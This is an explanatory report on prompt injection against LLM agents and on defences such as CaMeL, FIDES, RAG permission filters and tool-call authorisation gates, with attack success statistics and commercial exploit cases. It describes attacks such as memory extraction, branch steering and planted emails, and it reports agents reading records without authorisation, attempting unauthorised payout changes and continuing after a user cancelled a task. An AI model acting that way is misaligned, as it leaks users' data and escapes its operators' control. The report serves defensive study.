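Results on Gray Swan's tests have improved quickly. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that on an earlier benchmark with 19 scenarios, a single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 but 0.1% against Claude Mythos Preview. The rate for Mythos Preview was still near zero at 100 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model up to September 2026 on the external test of indirect injection.

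Progress against prompt injection has been less consistent for text that users supply themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the model became worse at resisting instructions in text that staff paste in. Pasted text is part of the user's message, and nothing marks it as someone else's. If a retail employee copies a supplier's email into the chat, the agent may mistake instructions in the email for the employee's.

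OpenAI's figures show a similar gap between kinds of input. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model scored 99.99% against direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% against indirect injection.

*FrontierBreach*, by the AI security company PromptArmor, tests recent models from several developers on the same long professional tasks, such as recommending trades for a bond portfolio. PromptArmor adds attacks modelled on ones its researchers have found. The attacks' goals include theft, ransomware and tampering with systems. Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of tests across the first 21 models, and in 91.4% of tests against Grok 4.5.

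| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan competition, late 2025 | 0.5% | Each attempt counted; people adapted and retried |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gray Swan competition, late 2025 | 8.5% | Each attempt counted; people adapted and retried |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Gray Swan benchmark, 19 scenarios | 0.1% | One attempt |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | FrontierBreach | 2.4% | Generated attacks, "k=5" |
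| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierBreach | 7.6% | Generated attacks, "k=5" |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierBreach | 10.0% | Generated attacks, "k=5" |

The rows can't be ranked across tests. Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than the much older Opus 4.5 because PromptArmor used different tasks and chose attacks that work on current models. PromptArmor also has a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable. The differences at the top of its list are also small. Its percentages are all consistent with 210 results per model, which would mean five successful attacks against Gemini 4 Carbon (2.4%) and 21 against Fable 5.2 (10.0%).

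### What repeated attempts add

An outsider can send the retailer a hundred emails as easily as one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At a success rate of 1%, 100 attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Rates that look negligible for one email become serious for a patient adversary:

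| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | More than 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 58.9% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

Published results don't always specify whether a success rate is for a single attempt or for at least one success in several attempts. Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 as a coding agent, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the rate for a single attempt, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is far safer. PromptArmor's "k=5" is ambiguous in the same way. A 10% chance that at least one of five independent attempts works corresponds to 2.1% per attempt.

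Real attempts are rarely independent. Some tasks are much easier to attack than others, and the average success rate doesn't show this. Suppose attacks on half of the retailer's tasks succeed 2% of the time, and attacks on the other half never succeed. The average is 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task succeed at least once only 43% of the time, because more attempts don't help with the safe half.

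VentureBeat reports that a single attack attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a screen without extra safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If the attempts without safeguards had been independent, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked.

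The Gray Swan competition also suggests that an agent's failures are concentrated in certain tasks. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario if spread evenly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 30 scenarios should have been breached, but only 13 were. The retailer would therefore learn more from a list of the tasks on which its agent fails than from one average failure rate.

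Adaptation can have the opposite effect, because a person who studies each failure can improve the next attempt, so the success rate may rise over time. In the competition, total successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, but for some models they rose faster at times, when participants seem to have found a template that worked and reused it. Once an adversary has such a template, the next email is much more likely to succeed than the average attempt.

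The formula also assumes that nobody responds to the failures. If the retailer's staff notice 20 strange emails from one sender and block the address, the adversary may never reach the hundredth attempt. An adversary who sends one email to each of 100 companies gets the same number of attempts, but each company has only one email to notice.

### Extracting an agent's memory of earlier users

Some agents store past requests and their own solutions for reuse. When a new request comes in, the agent retrieves similar records from this memory and puts them in the model's prompt as examples. If all users share the memory, the agent can retrieve one user's records in response to another user's request.

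Bo Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, tested an attack called MEXTRA on two agents, each with a memory of 200 records. One agent wrote code to answer questions about patients' health records, and the other shopped on a website. The adversary could only send requests as an ordinary user. The attack asked the agent to output the earlier requests it had retrieved, in a form that fit the agent's normal work, because an agent that produces code or clicks may have no free-text answer in which to reveal them.

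| Agent | Records retrieved per request | Requests sent | Distinct records extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 4 | 30 | 50 of 200 |
| Web shopping | 3 | 30 | 26 of 200 |

Thirty requests to the health agent could retrieve at most 120 records, and the attack extracted 50 distinct ones, or 42% of that limit. Part of the shortfall came from retrieving the same records more than once, as with RAG databases. The attack extracted more records when each request retrieved more of them.

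The stored requests may be more sensitive than the text suggests. A doctor's question about a named patient's HIV medication reveals information about the patient even if the answer is missing. At the retailer, an employee might have asked the agent to check whether a colleague had misused the staff discount.

Natanzi and Tang recommend isolating memories. If the retailer stores each customer's memory separately and selects it by login, a customer who tries MEXTRA gets back only their own requests. But the health agent keeps old solutions so that one doctor's question can help it answer another's, and separate memories would prevent this. A builder could keep a shared memory of the code and first remove names and other details from the requests, although automatic removal may miss some. Planted text that the agent reads while working for a user could still reach that user's memory.

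### Keeping planted text out of the plan

Training makes models better at resisting planted text, but they still have to notice it every time. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure to separate instructions from data "instruction boundary collapse". Because some attacks worked across many models, Dziemian and colleagues conclude that better training needs to be combined with designs that restrict what untrusted text can affect.

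CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), splits the work between two models. Suppose a retail employee asks the agent to reply to the latest complaint with the delivery date of the replacement table:

1. The planning model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program that finds the latest complaint, extracts the order number, looks up the delivery date and replies to the sender.
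2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. When the program needs something from the email, a second model reads the email and returns the order number. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against the organisation's rules.

Planted text in the complaint reaches only the second model, so it can't add a step that searches the customer database or emails the results elsewhere. It can still make the second model return another customer's order number. The lookup would then fetch that customer's delivery date, and the rules in the fourth step would have to stop the agent from sending it.

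CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. It also used two to three times as many tokens, because the planning model has to write a program and sometimes correct it.

The guarantees cover tool calls and the flow of data, but not the truth of what the agent writes, so a planted sentence can still distort a summary. Some information can also leak through the pattern of permitted actions. If a program loads an outside web page once for every unpaid invoice, the page's owner can count the visits to learn how many invoices are unpaid. Debenedetti and colleagues describe such leaks and offer a stricter mode that prevents some of them.

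Tasks whose steps depend on the content the agent reads are the hardest to fit into this design. If an employee tells the agent to follow the instructions in the latest supplier email, the planning model can't determine the steps without the email. The agent must either let the email influence the plan, which removes the protection, or go back to the employee with a list of proposed actions.

### Tracking where private data may go

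FIDES, which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and the other records who may read it. When the agent combines several pieces, the result is trusted only if all of them are, and its permitted readers are the people who may read every piece:

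readers(result) = readers(*d*1) ∩ readers(*d*2) ∩ … ∩ readers(*dn*)

FIDES lets the agent send a result only if every recipient is allowed to read all the data behind it. Bhatt and colleagues apply the same test to answers with several readers, while FIDES applies it to each tool call. Suppose planted text gets the retailer's agent to try to email a customer list to an outside address. Only customer-service staff may read that list, so FIDES blocks the email even if the model doesn't detect the attack.

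Labels can easily spread too far. Once the model has read an untrusted email, the email might influence everything it does afterwards, so a simple system would have to block every important action for the rest of the task. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable that the planning model can refer to but not read. When the planning model needs information from the email, a separate model without tools answers in a fixed format, such as one of five types of complaint. Text planted in the email could make the separate model choose the wrong type, but that answer can't pass a new instruction to the planning model.

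The rule on trusted sources and the rule on readers stop different attacks. The first can stop a planted instruction from triggering a payment, even if no private data leaves the company. The second can keep the agent from putting a confidential revenue figure into a draft to an outsider, including when an employee asks for it by mistake. Both rules depend on accurate labels, just as Bhatt and colleagues' rule depends on accurate permission lists.

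Labels can also block useful work, such as telling a customer a delivery date from the internal schedule. Someone has to decide that the customer who ordered the table may see its delivery date but not the rest of the schedule. The retailer would need many such exceptions, and an attacker may try to exploit each one with planted text. Limiting which tools an agent may call reduces the number of ways data can leave, but it doesn't control what data the agent sends through the remaining tools.

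### Plans for agents that operate a screen

CaMeL's planning model can write a program in advance because each tool's function is known. An agent that operates a screen normally reads the page before every click, and an adversary may control part of that page. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) has the planning model write a full plan with branches before the agent views anything on the screen. Under such a plan, the agent might log in if a login page appears and otherwise open the order list.

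On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. This loss of at least 43% is much larger than CaMeL's on AgentDojo. A plan written in advance can't cover every case, such as when a button moves or an unexpected window appears.

Planted instructions could no longer add steps to the plan, but Foerster and colleagues found that an adversary could still influence which branch the agent took. In this attack, which they call branch steering, a web page shows a false button or message that satisfies one of the plan's conditions, and the agent follows a legitimate branch at the wrong time. If the retailer's plan included a branch for exporting the order list, a fake message on a supplier's page might trigger the export. The plan therefore shouldn't include that branch unless the employee's task requires it.

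## Experiments on permission checks in retrieval and tool calls

CaMeL and FIDES limit what an agent can do with data after software has fetched it. A permission check works earlier and keeps the agent from getting data its user is not allowed to read. Several teams have measured how well such checks work, first in RAG searches and more recently in tool calls.

### Where a RAG system can check permissions

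Relevance scores take no account of who is asking. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, define a secure search by adding the missing condition. For a question *q* from user *u*, the system should return only the passages *d* for which

relevance(*q*, *d*) > *θ* AND permission(*u*, *d*) = granted

Here *θ* is the lowest relevance score the builder accepts. An adversary can try to meet the first condition by rewording the question, but rewording doesn't affect the second, which depends on a permission list.

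A builder can apply the second condition at different points:

| Where the check happens | What the answering model reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before ranking: the search considers only permitted passages | Permitted passages | Some fast indexes miss good matches when a filter is on |
| After ranking: the search picks its best matches, then software drops the forbidden ones | Permitted passages | Few passages may be left |
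| In the model: the prompt contains everything, with an instruction to withhold what the user may not see | Everything | The model may misjudge, or an adversary may talk it round |

The first two need a record of who may read each document. The builder can keep this record in OpenFGA, an open-source permission system, and the RAG pipeline checks it so that it returns only content the user may see.

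Suppose a customer asks the retailer's agent, "Can I get a refund for my cracked table?", and the system passes five passages to the model. The ten best matches in the store are:

| Rank | Passage | May this customer read it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memo on staff refund limits | No |
| 2 | Another customer's complaint about a cracked table | No |
| 3 | Public warranty terms | Yes |
| 4 | A second customer's complaint | No |
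| 5 | Contract with the table's supplier | No |
| 6 | This customer's order confirmation | Yes |
| 7 | Public guide to reporting damage | Yes |
| 8 | Another customer's refund record | No |
| 9 | This customer's earlier email | Yes |
| 10 | Public returns policy | Yes |

A filter after ranking takes the first five passages and drops four of them, so the model answers from the warranty terms alone, without the customer's own order. A filter before ranking skips the forbidden passages and returns the ones that rank 3, 6, 7, 9 and 10 in the unfiltered list.

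The late filter could reach the same result by fetching ten passages instead of five. If the user may read a share *f* of the store, and permitted passages are no more relevant than the rest, the search has to fetch about 5 / *f* passages to find five permitted ones. In the invented organisation with 1,000,000 documents, that means 250 passages for the employee who may read 20,000 documents and 125,000 for the customer who may read 40. Real customers mostly ask about their own orders, so their documents would rank higher, but the search would still have to fetch a large number of passages for a public chat window.

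### What Arceo and Narsing measured

Arceo and Narsing built a shared store of 300 documents, with 100 for each of three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal). Tenants are groups that use one system but must not see each other's data. In each set-up, the researchers ran 300 probes in which a user from one tenant asked for another tenant's material. A probe counted as a leak if the search returned at least one forbidden chunk.

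The permission filter reduced the share of probes that leaked from 98–100% to zero. The high rate without the filter is partly due to the design, since every probe targeted forbidden documents, which were naturally the closest match. In a separate test with artificial embeddings, 52% of queries leaked without a filter.

Another 90 probes contained prompt injections, such as instructions to ignore earlier rules or claims to be someone with more authority. Between 62% and 80% of them retrieved another tenant's data without the filter, and none did with it. Ninety probes is a small sample, but the filter's design supports the result better than the count does. The filter looks up the user's rights without taking the question into account, so an injection in the question does not affect the lookup.

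The filter added about 19 milliseconds to a search. The request to the server that confirms the user's identity took 14 milliseconds, and evaluating the policy took less than one millisecond. The commercial model in the test took three to seven seconds to answer, so users would not notice the added delay.

The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

| Assumption | What could go wrong at the retailer |
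|---|---|
| The login system links each user to the right tenant | A shared login for warehouse staff carries a manager's rights |
| Each document receives an owner label when it enters the store, and the label doesn't change | Someone uploads a payroll file to the folder for product manuals |
| The model may leak anything in its prompt | Nothing, since the design already expects the worst of the model |
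| The vector database really applies the filters it receives | A software update changes how the database treats a missing label |

Arceo and Narsing exclude several threats, including a compromised server, facts the model learned in training, and timing leaks of the kind Espiritu and Cash exploited. Their test also separates whole tenants. The second assumption is harder to meet within one company, where employees' rights overlap and change often.

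The filter stopped every leak, even when the user's own application ran the agent's loop and called the filtered search. But a tampered application could call an unfiltered search instead and retrieve everything. Running the loop on the server prevents this, but it added about three seconds per answer in the tests, and at high load the server handled roughly half as many requests as the design that ran in the application.

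Late filtering also kept leaks at zero, but it made the search nearly useless in a large store. Arceo and Narsing measured recall, the share of the passages a user should get that appear in the top five results. The search fetched five times as many candidates as it needed.

| Chunks in the store | Recall with a filter after ranking |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 0.2% |

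Arceo and Narsing report that databases that filter during the search kept full recall at every size. Recall may be lower with some indexes, because a filter can remove embeddings that an HNSW search passes through to reach the best matches. Database researchers have found that such filters violate the assumptions behind approximate indexes, so a builder should measure recall with the filter on before relying on it.

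### A filter for memories with several audiences

Sibo Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, tested permission checks on a personal agent that talks with its owner, with other individuals and with groups, and keeps everything in one long-term memory. Each remembered item has a label listing who was present when the agent learned it. The item may enter the model's context only if

everyone present now ⊆ everyone allowed to see the item

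This is close to the rule that Bhatt and colleagues proposed for answers with several readers. When Bob writes to the agent alone, it can mention a fact from a group chat that included him, but not one Alice shared in private. If the software can't tell who is present, it allows only public items.

The test used 10,000 invented conversation histories. When the agent searched its memory by relevance alone, forbidden items entered 82,266 of 100,000 contexts. Two separately built versions of the permission check each assembled 100,000 contexts, none of which contained a forbidden item.

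The search retrieved more useful memories with the permission check than without it, finding 97.2% of the evidence people were entitled to, compared with 67.4%. Without the check, forbidden items take up places that permitted ones could have had, as in the cracked-table example. When Sibo Liu added up to eight similar facts about other people for one type of question, recall without permissions fell from 97.4% to 61.6%, while recall with them stayed at 97.4%.

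Keeping a separate memory for each conversation also prevented every exposure, but its recall was only 74.0% because Bob's private chat could no longer use information from the group chat he had been part of.

Without permission checks, four in five contexts contained a forbidden item, but only 7 of 9,984 answers gave a fact about the wrong person. A test that scored only the answers would therefore have rated the unprotected agent as almost perfectly safe. The questions were ordinary, though. An adversary would ask for the forbidden item directly, and if it was already in the context, only a refusal by the model would prevent its disclosure.

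The histories came from templates, and the search matched words instead of embeddings, so the recall figures may not carry over to a typical RAG database. The zero result depends less on these choices, because it follows from the permission rule as long as the labels and identities are correct.

### Why one late filter exposed 86% and another exposed nothing

Published figures for filtering after ranking seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues, who surveyed 118 defence papers, cite Namboothiri's *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026) for the finding that this pattern exposes unauthorised context in 86.1% of queries, but Sibo Liu's filter, also applied after ranking, exposed none in 60,000 contexts.

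The two almost certainly counted at different stages. Sibo Liu counted a forbidden item only if it was in the exact context the model received. The late filter in that study ranked 20 items without regard to permissions, dropped the forbidden ones and then assembled the context, so its design guaranteed a score of zero. Namboothiri argues that the permission check must come before any learned component, including a model that ranks search results. On that view, a forbidden passage is exposed as soon as the search fetches it, even if software removes it afterward.

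Sibo Liu's own data supports this reading. Without permission checks, the same search returned a forbidden item in its top five results in 82% of cases, so a count taken just before the late filter ran would have been close to Namboothiri's figure.

The relevant count depends on what happens between the search and the filter. If the retailer's own server discards the forbidden passages in memory, an adversary gets no text from them. If the system first sends all 20 passages to another company's model for re-ranking, or writes them to a log that support staff can read, 86.1% is the more relevant number.

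The two sources also differ on recall because their stores differ in size. Late filtering did not reduce recall for Sibo Liu's agent, since eight distracting facts could never fill a window of 20. In Arceo and Narsing's largest store, other tenants' chunks filled the window nearly every time.

### A leak rate that comes from simulated bugs

*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) reports a much lower leak rate for late filtering, 0.2%. It compares a design that searches first and then applies permissions in application code with one that does both in a single database query. Over 1,000 queries, the first design leaked on two and the second on none.

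The 0.2% reflects how often the simulation made the application's filter fail, not how often real systems leak. A real bug might affect one query in a million or every query from one department. The test does show that a late filter has to be written correctly in every place that searches the store.

Budigi and Sirigiri argue that nobody can forget the filter in their design, because the database applies it. But their sample query names the tenant and the permitted users in its own text, so a programmer could leave those lines out of the next query. PostgreSQL's row-level security is a stronger safeguard because it attaches the rule to the table, so the rule applies even to queries that don't mention it.

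The speed measurements weaken one argument for filtering late. On 50,000 documents, a search restricted by tenant and category took 0.46 milliseconds as a single query and 1.77 milliseconds in the split design. The split design was simulated with two tables in one database standing in for two products, so the gap could be larger or smaller in practice.

### Telling the model to withhold

Some developers put every passage into the prompt and rely on the model to respect the user's role. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that authorisation must instead be deterministic and happen outside the model. Experiments show that models have become fairly good at following access rules, but not good enough to replace a filter.

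*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models answer when a user's role permits it and refuse when it doesn't. Adding a separate verification step reduced how often the model wrongly granted access, while fine-tuning struck a better balance between safety and useful answers. But every system became less reliable as the policies grew longer and more complex. A real company's policies are long. The retailer would have to describe the rights of customers, warehouse staff, support staff and managers, with exceptions for each, and the model would have to apply all of them correctly to every question.

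*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) covers agents with tools and includes tasks where the agent must confirm that access is allowed before it reads a record. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra read records without authorisation in 13.9% of runs on these tasks. When the researchers gave it a checklist to work through first, the rate fell to zero. The sample is small (13.9% would fit five failures in 36 runs), and the improvement wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Still, the result suggests that the model can apply the rule but sometimes doesn't unless prompted.

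The retailer could reasonably add a checklist, since doing so takes little effort. It would help most against accidental mistakes, because an adversary can write in a planted email that the checks are already complete, and that email enters the same prompt as the checklist.

### Wrong labels and uncertain identities

A permission filter is only as accurate as its labels, and in a large store even a small error rate can expose many documents. In the invented organisation, the employee may not read 980,000 of the 1,000,000 documents. If one in a thousand of those has a label that wrongly admits all staff, the employee gains access to 980 more documents. Similarity search works well for finding the interesting ones.

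Labels also go out of date. Budigi and Sirigiri measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between updating a document's details and updating its embedding when the two were in separate systems. Keeping both in one database and writing them in one transaction closed the gap. This doesn't help when the permissions come from another system, such as a shared drive, because the RAG database keeps the old ones until it next synchronises.

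Mistakes about identity have the same effect as mistakes in labels. In a smaller study, Sibo Liu gave the agent faulty evidence about who was present, including forged, missing and conflicting identities. The agent had 13 opportunities to expose a forbidden item and 43 to retrieve one the people present were entitled to.

| What the agent does when identity is uncertain | Forbidden items exposed | Permitted items lost |
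|---|---|---|
| Carries on as normal | 11 of 13 | 1 of 43 |
| Uses only public items | 0 of 13 | 15 of 43 |
| Holds new items back until identity is clear | 0 of 13 | 27 of 43 |
| Treats new items as private to the owner until identity is clear | 0 of 13 | 11 of 43 |

Every cautious policy prevented the exposures, but each also withheld at least a quarter of the permitted items. Similarly, if the retailer's overnight agent used only public documents to answer messages from unknown addresses, genuine customers who wrote from a different address would get worse replies.

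### Links that cross a permission boundary

Some RAG systems store documents as a graph. They first find a few passages similar to the question, then follow links to related ones. If the system checks permissions only in the first step, the links can lead to documents the user isn't allowed to read. At the retailer, a customer's own complaint might link to the table model, the table model to its supplier, and the supplier to a confidential contract. The customer is allowed to read the complaint, but following those three links would also put the contract in the prompt.

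*Retrieval Pivot* (Thornton, 2026) deals with this route. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the defence as checking authorisation at each hop, so the walk stops when it reaches something the user may not read. With this check, the retailer's system would follow the link to the table model and perhaps to the supplier's name, but not to the contract.

Adding permission checks makes a system more dependent on correct labels. Liu and colleagues report that the defence was still vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the documents had randomly corrupted labels. Such errors do more harm in a graph than in a flat store, because one mislabelled document can provide a path to its neighbours. Tests with random corruption may also understate the problem, because real errors cluster, for example when an administrator sets the wrong permission on a whole folder.

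### Roles and rules that a model guesses

Many companies have documents without usable labels, and some researchers have tried using a model to decide who should see what. ARBITER, a 2025 system by Lorenzo and colleagues, uses a language model to filter passages according to the user's role. Liu and colleagues report that it was right on 85% of 389 queries and wrong on about 58. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.89. A simple rule-based filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

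The same survey describes a filter for confidential company projects that caught only 74.35% of the cases it should have when the question didn't name the project. An adversary has good reason to leave the name out. For example, someone who wants the retailer's plans for a new range of chairs can ask what the designers are working on this spring.

A model may still be useful for proposing labels. The retailer could run one over its old files once, have staff review the documents that look sensitive, and then use the labels in an ordinary filter. Someone could find and correct a wrong label. If a model instead checked every question, an adversary could keep rewording a question until the model made a mistake.

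Of the 26 papers in the survey that mainly measured whether a system blocks access, 96% reported an improvement, and an adaptive attacker recovered the protected information in only 4%. The survey's warnings about weak adversaries and researchers who test their own defences also apply to these results. According to the survey, a permission filter also doesn't stop copying by users who are allowed to retrieve a document but not to copy it, such as subscribers to a licensed database.

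### Checking a tool's name and checking its inputs

Permission checks on tool calls can fail in a way that RAG filters don't, because the model chooses both the tool and the values it passes in. Suppose the retailer's agent has a tool that looks up an order by customer number, and a planted email gets the model to call it with a stranger's number. The call passes both checks because the tool is on the agent's list and the number has the right format, but neither check tests whether the user is allowed to see that customer's order.

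In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let builders limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. Builders can add such a check, but the audit doesn't cover how many do.

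To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The software ran it. The same call failed after he added ScopeGate, a small program that sits between the model and its tools and applies these checks in turn:

1. The tool must be in the operator's policy.
2. Restricted inputs, such as an account number, must be in an approved set.
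3. An amount of money must be a real number within a ceiling.
4. An action that changes something must have a trusted key, which prevents repeats.
5. Anything that hasn't passed is refused, including a call that causes an error.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared unauthorised calls. In a further test, a model attacked it over 40 rounds and learned the reason for each refusal. All 29 of the model's unauthorised attempts failed, and all ten legitimate calls went through. Ordinary code like ScopeGate's resists persuasion but can still have bugs. The prepared attacks exposed one in an earlier version, which accepted the special value "not a number" as an amount because the comparison with the ceiling didn't reject it.

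The approved values must never come from a model, even indirectly. If the agent could read an email and add an account to the approved set, text planted in that email could corrupt the policy as well as the call.

These experiments concern payments, and they don't measure how often a name check would miss a request for the wrong person's data. The approved set is also simpler for payments, because a merchant has one or two payout accounts that seldom change. For an order lookup, the approved set depends on who is asking. An agent serving a customer can take the customer number from the login instead of from the model. An employee deals with many customers, so the employee's agent has to accept a number from the model, and the software needs to check each number against that employee's cases.

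Some models attempt such calls far more often than others. In a companion test by Mellafe Zuvic, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 leading models. GPT-4o mini attempted it in every trial and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. Companies tend to choose cheaper models for high-volume jobs such as customer service, so a check outside the model is more valuable there.

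### What per-task limits add

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, did test whether a tool list catches requests for the wrong data. Their system gives an agent a grant for one task. The grant names its holder, the purpose, the kinds of data the holder may move, the operations it may perform and the destinations it may send to. Software outside the model compares every proposed action with the grant. If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the second grant can only be narrower:

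data(child) ⊆ data(parent), and likewise for operations and destinations

In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the main agent passes the formatting to a helper. The contract contains a hidden instruction for the helper to send the terms to an outside address. The helper's grant lists only the reply to the user as a destination, so the software blocks the transfer.

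An experiment compared DelegateGuard with an allowlist, which permits an action if its destination is on the workflow's list. In five tests, the agent used a permitted destination but moved a kind of data that the task didn't cover. In five others, it tried to continue after the user had cancelled the task. The allowlist let all ten actions through, and DelegateGuard blocked them all.

Ten constructed cases show that an allowlist has these blind spots, but not how often they matter in practice. The labels were also broad, such as "customer record", so a grant for customer records would not by itself stop the retailer's agent from opening the wrong customer's file. To prevent that, the builder would need a separate label for each customer or a check on the customer number like ScopeGate's.

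Against attacks that mostly stayed within the agent's permissions, the per-task grants did no better than the allowlist:

| Control | Attacks that leaked data, of 26 | Legitimate actions blocked, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| Allowlist of destinations | 3 | 0 |
| Monitor that blocks any output containing the secret | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

All three leaks under DelegateGuard involved a code-review agent whose legitimate job was to post comments that outsiders could read. The agent was allowed to handle the secret and allowed to post, so it could post the secret. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any check that ignores a message's content must treat a harmless comment and a stolen secret the same way if the destination is both permitted and visible to the adversary. The monitor that read the content caught every leak but also blocked replies that users were supposed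 to receive.

The retailer's email tool is such a destination whenever the agent replies to the person who sent the planted text. The main protection then is to limit what the agent may fetch.

The tests used small open models that were easy to fool. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and Llama 3.2 3B in 44. This helped test the permission-check software, because it had to refuse nearly every time, which it did. Each decision took the software one or two microseconds.

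### Who writes the limits

How well a per-task grant works depends on who or what writes it. Tran-Truong and colleagues varied the grant while keeping DelegateGuard's software unchanged. None of 45 attacks succeeded with the narrowest workable grant, but 30 did after the researchers added one outside address for convenience. The other 15 failed only because they came after the user had cancelled the task.

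*PRISM* (2026) describes a way to narrow an agent's privileges by experiment. A new agent has no history to show which privileges it needs, but its builder can run it repeatedly in a test environment, resetting the environment and changing the privileges between runs. PRISM cut the privileges attached to each role by 78.3%. The blast radius, a measure of the damage a hijacked agent could do, fell from 100% to 15.9%. The agents completed 78.2% of their tasks, though some of the tasks they failed might have failed with full privileges too. Surapani and colleagues describe a related system, AgenTRIM, which checks tool descriptions in advance and then narrows the set of tools at each step.

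Other designs check where the values in a call came from. *AGENTCAP* (2026) puts a gate between the agent and its tools and records the origin of each input, much as CaMeL does. If the account number for a transfer came from a transaction record that an outsider could have written, the gate can refuse the transfer even though the agent is authorised to make transfers. In controlled scenarios with one or several agents, AGENTCAP blocked every unauthorised attempt and allowed every legitimate operation. It wraps MCP servers and builds on the capabilities that Hardy preferred. For the retailer, it would distinguish a customer number that an employee typed from one that came from a stranger's email.

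These results are hard to compare because each team chose its own tasks and attacks. Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege, and recommend counting false refusals, delays and the burden on users alongside the attacks prevented. The DelegateGuard tests show why false refusals should be counted. Three of the 11 grants tested contained an error that made the software refuse all 45 legitimate actions: one had a wrong label, one lacked an operation and one stated the purpose too broadly. These errors let no attacks through, but a builder whose agent refuses everything will want to loosen the grant quickly, and adding one destination too many let 30 attacks succeed.

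## Demonstrations against commercial products

The experiments on permission checks mostly used small systems that researchers built for the purpose. Security companies have also attacked commercial products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and Salesforce Agentforce, and described what data they could take. The agents in these products differ in whose permissions they use, so comparing the attacks gives a rough idea of how much user scoping helps outside the laboratory.

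In every case, the service followed instructions that an adversary had written:

| Demonstration | Made public | How the instructions got in | Whose permissions the agent used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio customer-service agent | Mid-2025 | Email to the agent's inbox | Almost certainly its builder's |
| Salesforce Agentforce (ForcedLeak) | September 2025 | Public form for sales enquiries | Probably an employee's |
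| Jira Service Management | June 2025 | Support ticket | An employee's |
| Supabase with a coding agent | July 2025 | Support ticket | A key that opens the whole database |
| Slack AI | 2024 | Message in a public channel | The user's own |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | June 2025 | Email | The user's own |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (SearchLeak) | June 2026 | Link that the user clicks | The user's own |
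| Microsoft Copilot (CoSnitch) | August 2026 | Link, with help from the assistant's memory | The user's own |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (ReLeak) | December 2026 | Email | The user's own |

A demonstration shows that an attack worked at least once on one configuration, but not how often it would work elsewhere, because the researchers choose the set-up, can retry until something works and have little reason to publish their failures. Benchmarks such as AgentDojo measure success rates, but on simulated tools. Many of the flaws also have a severity score from 0 to 10. The score reflects how much damage an attack could do and how easy it would be to carry out, so a high score doesn't mean that anyone has been attacked.

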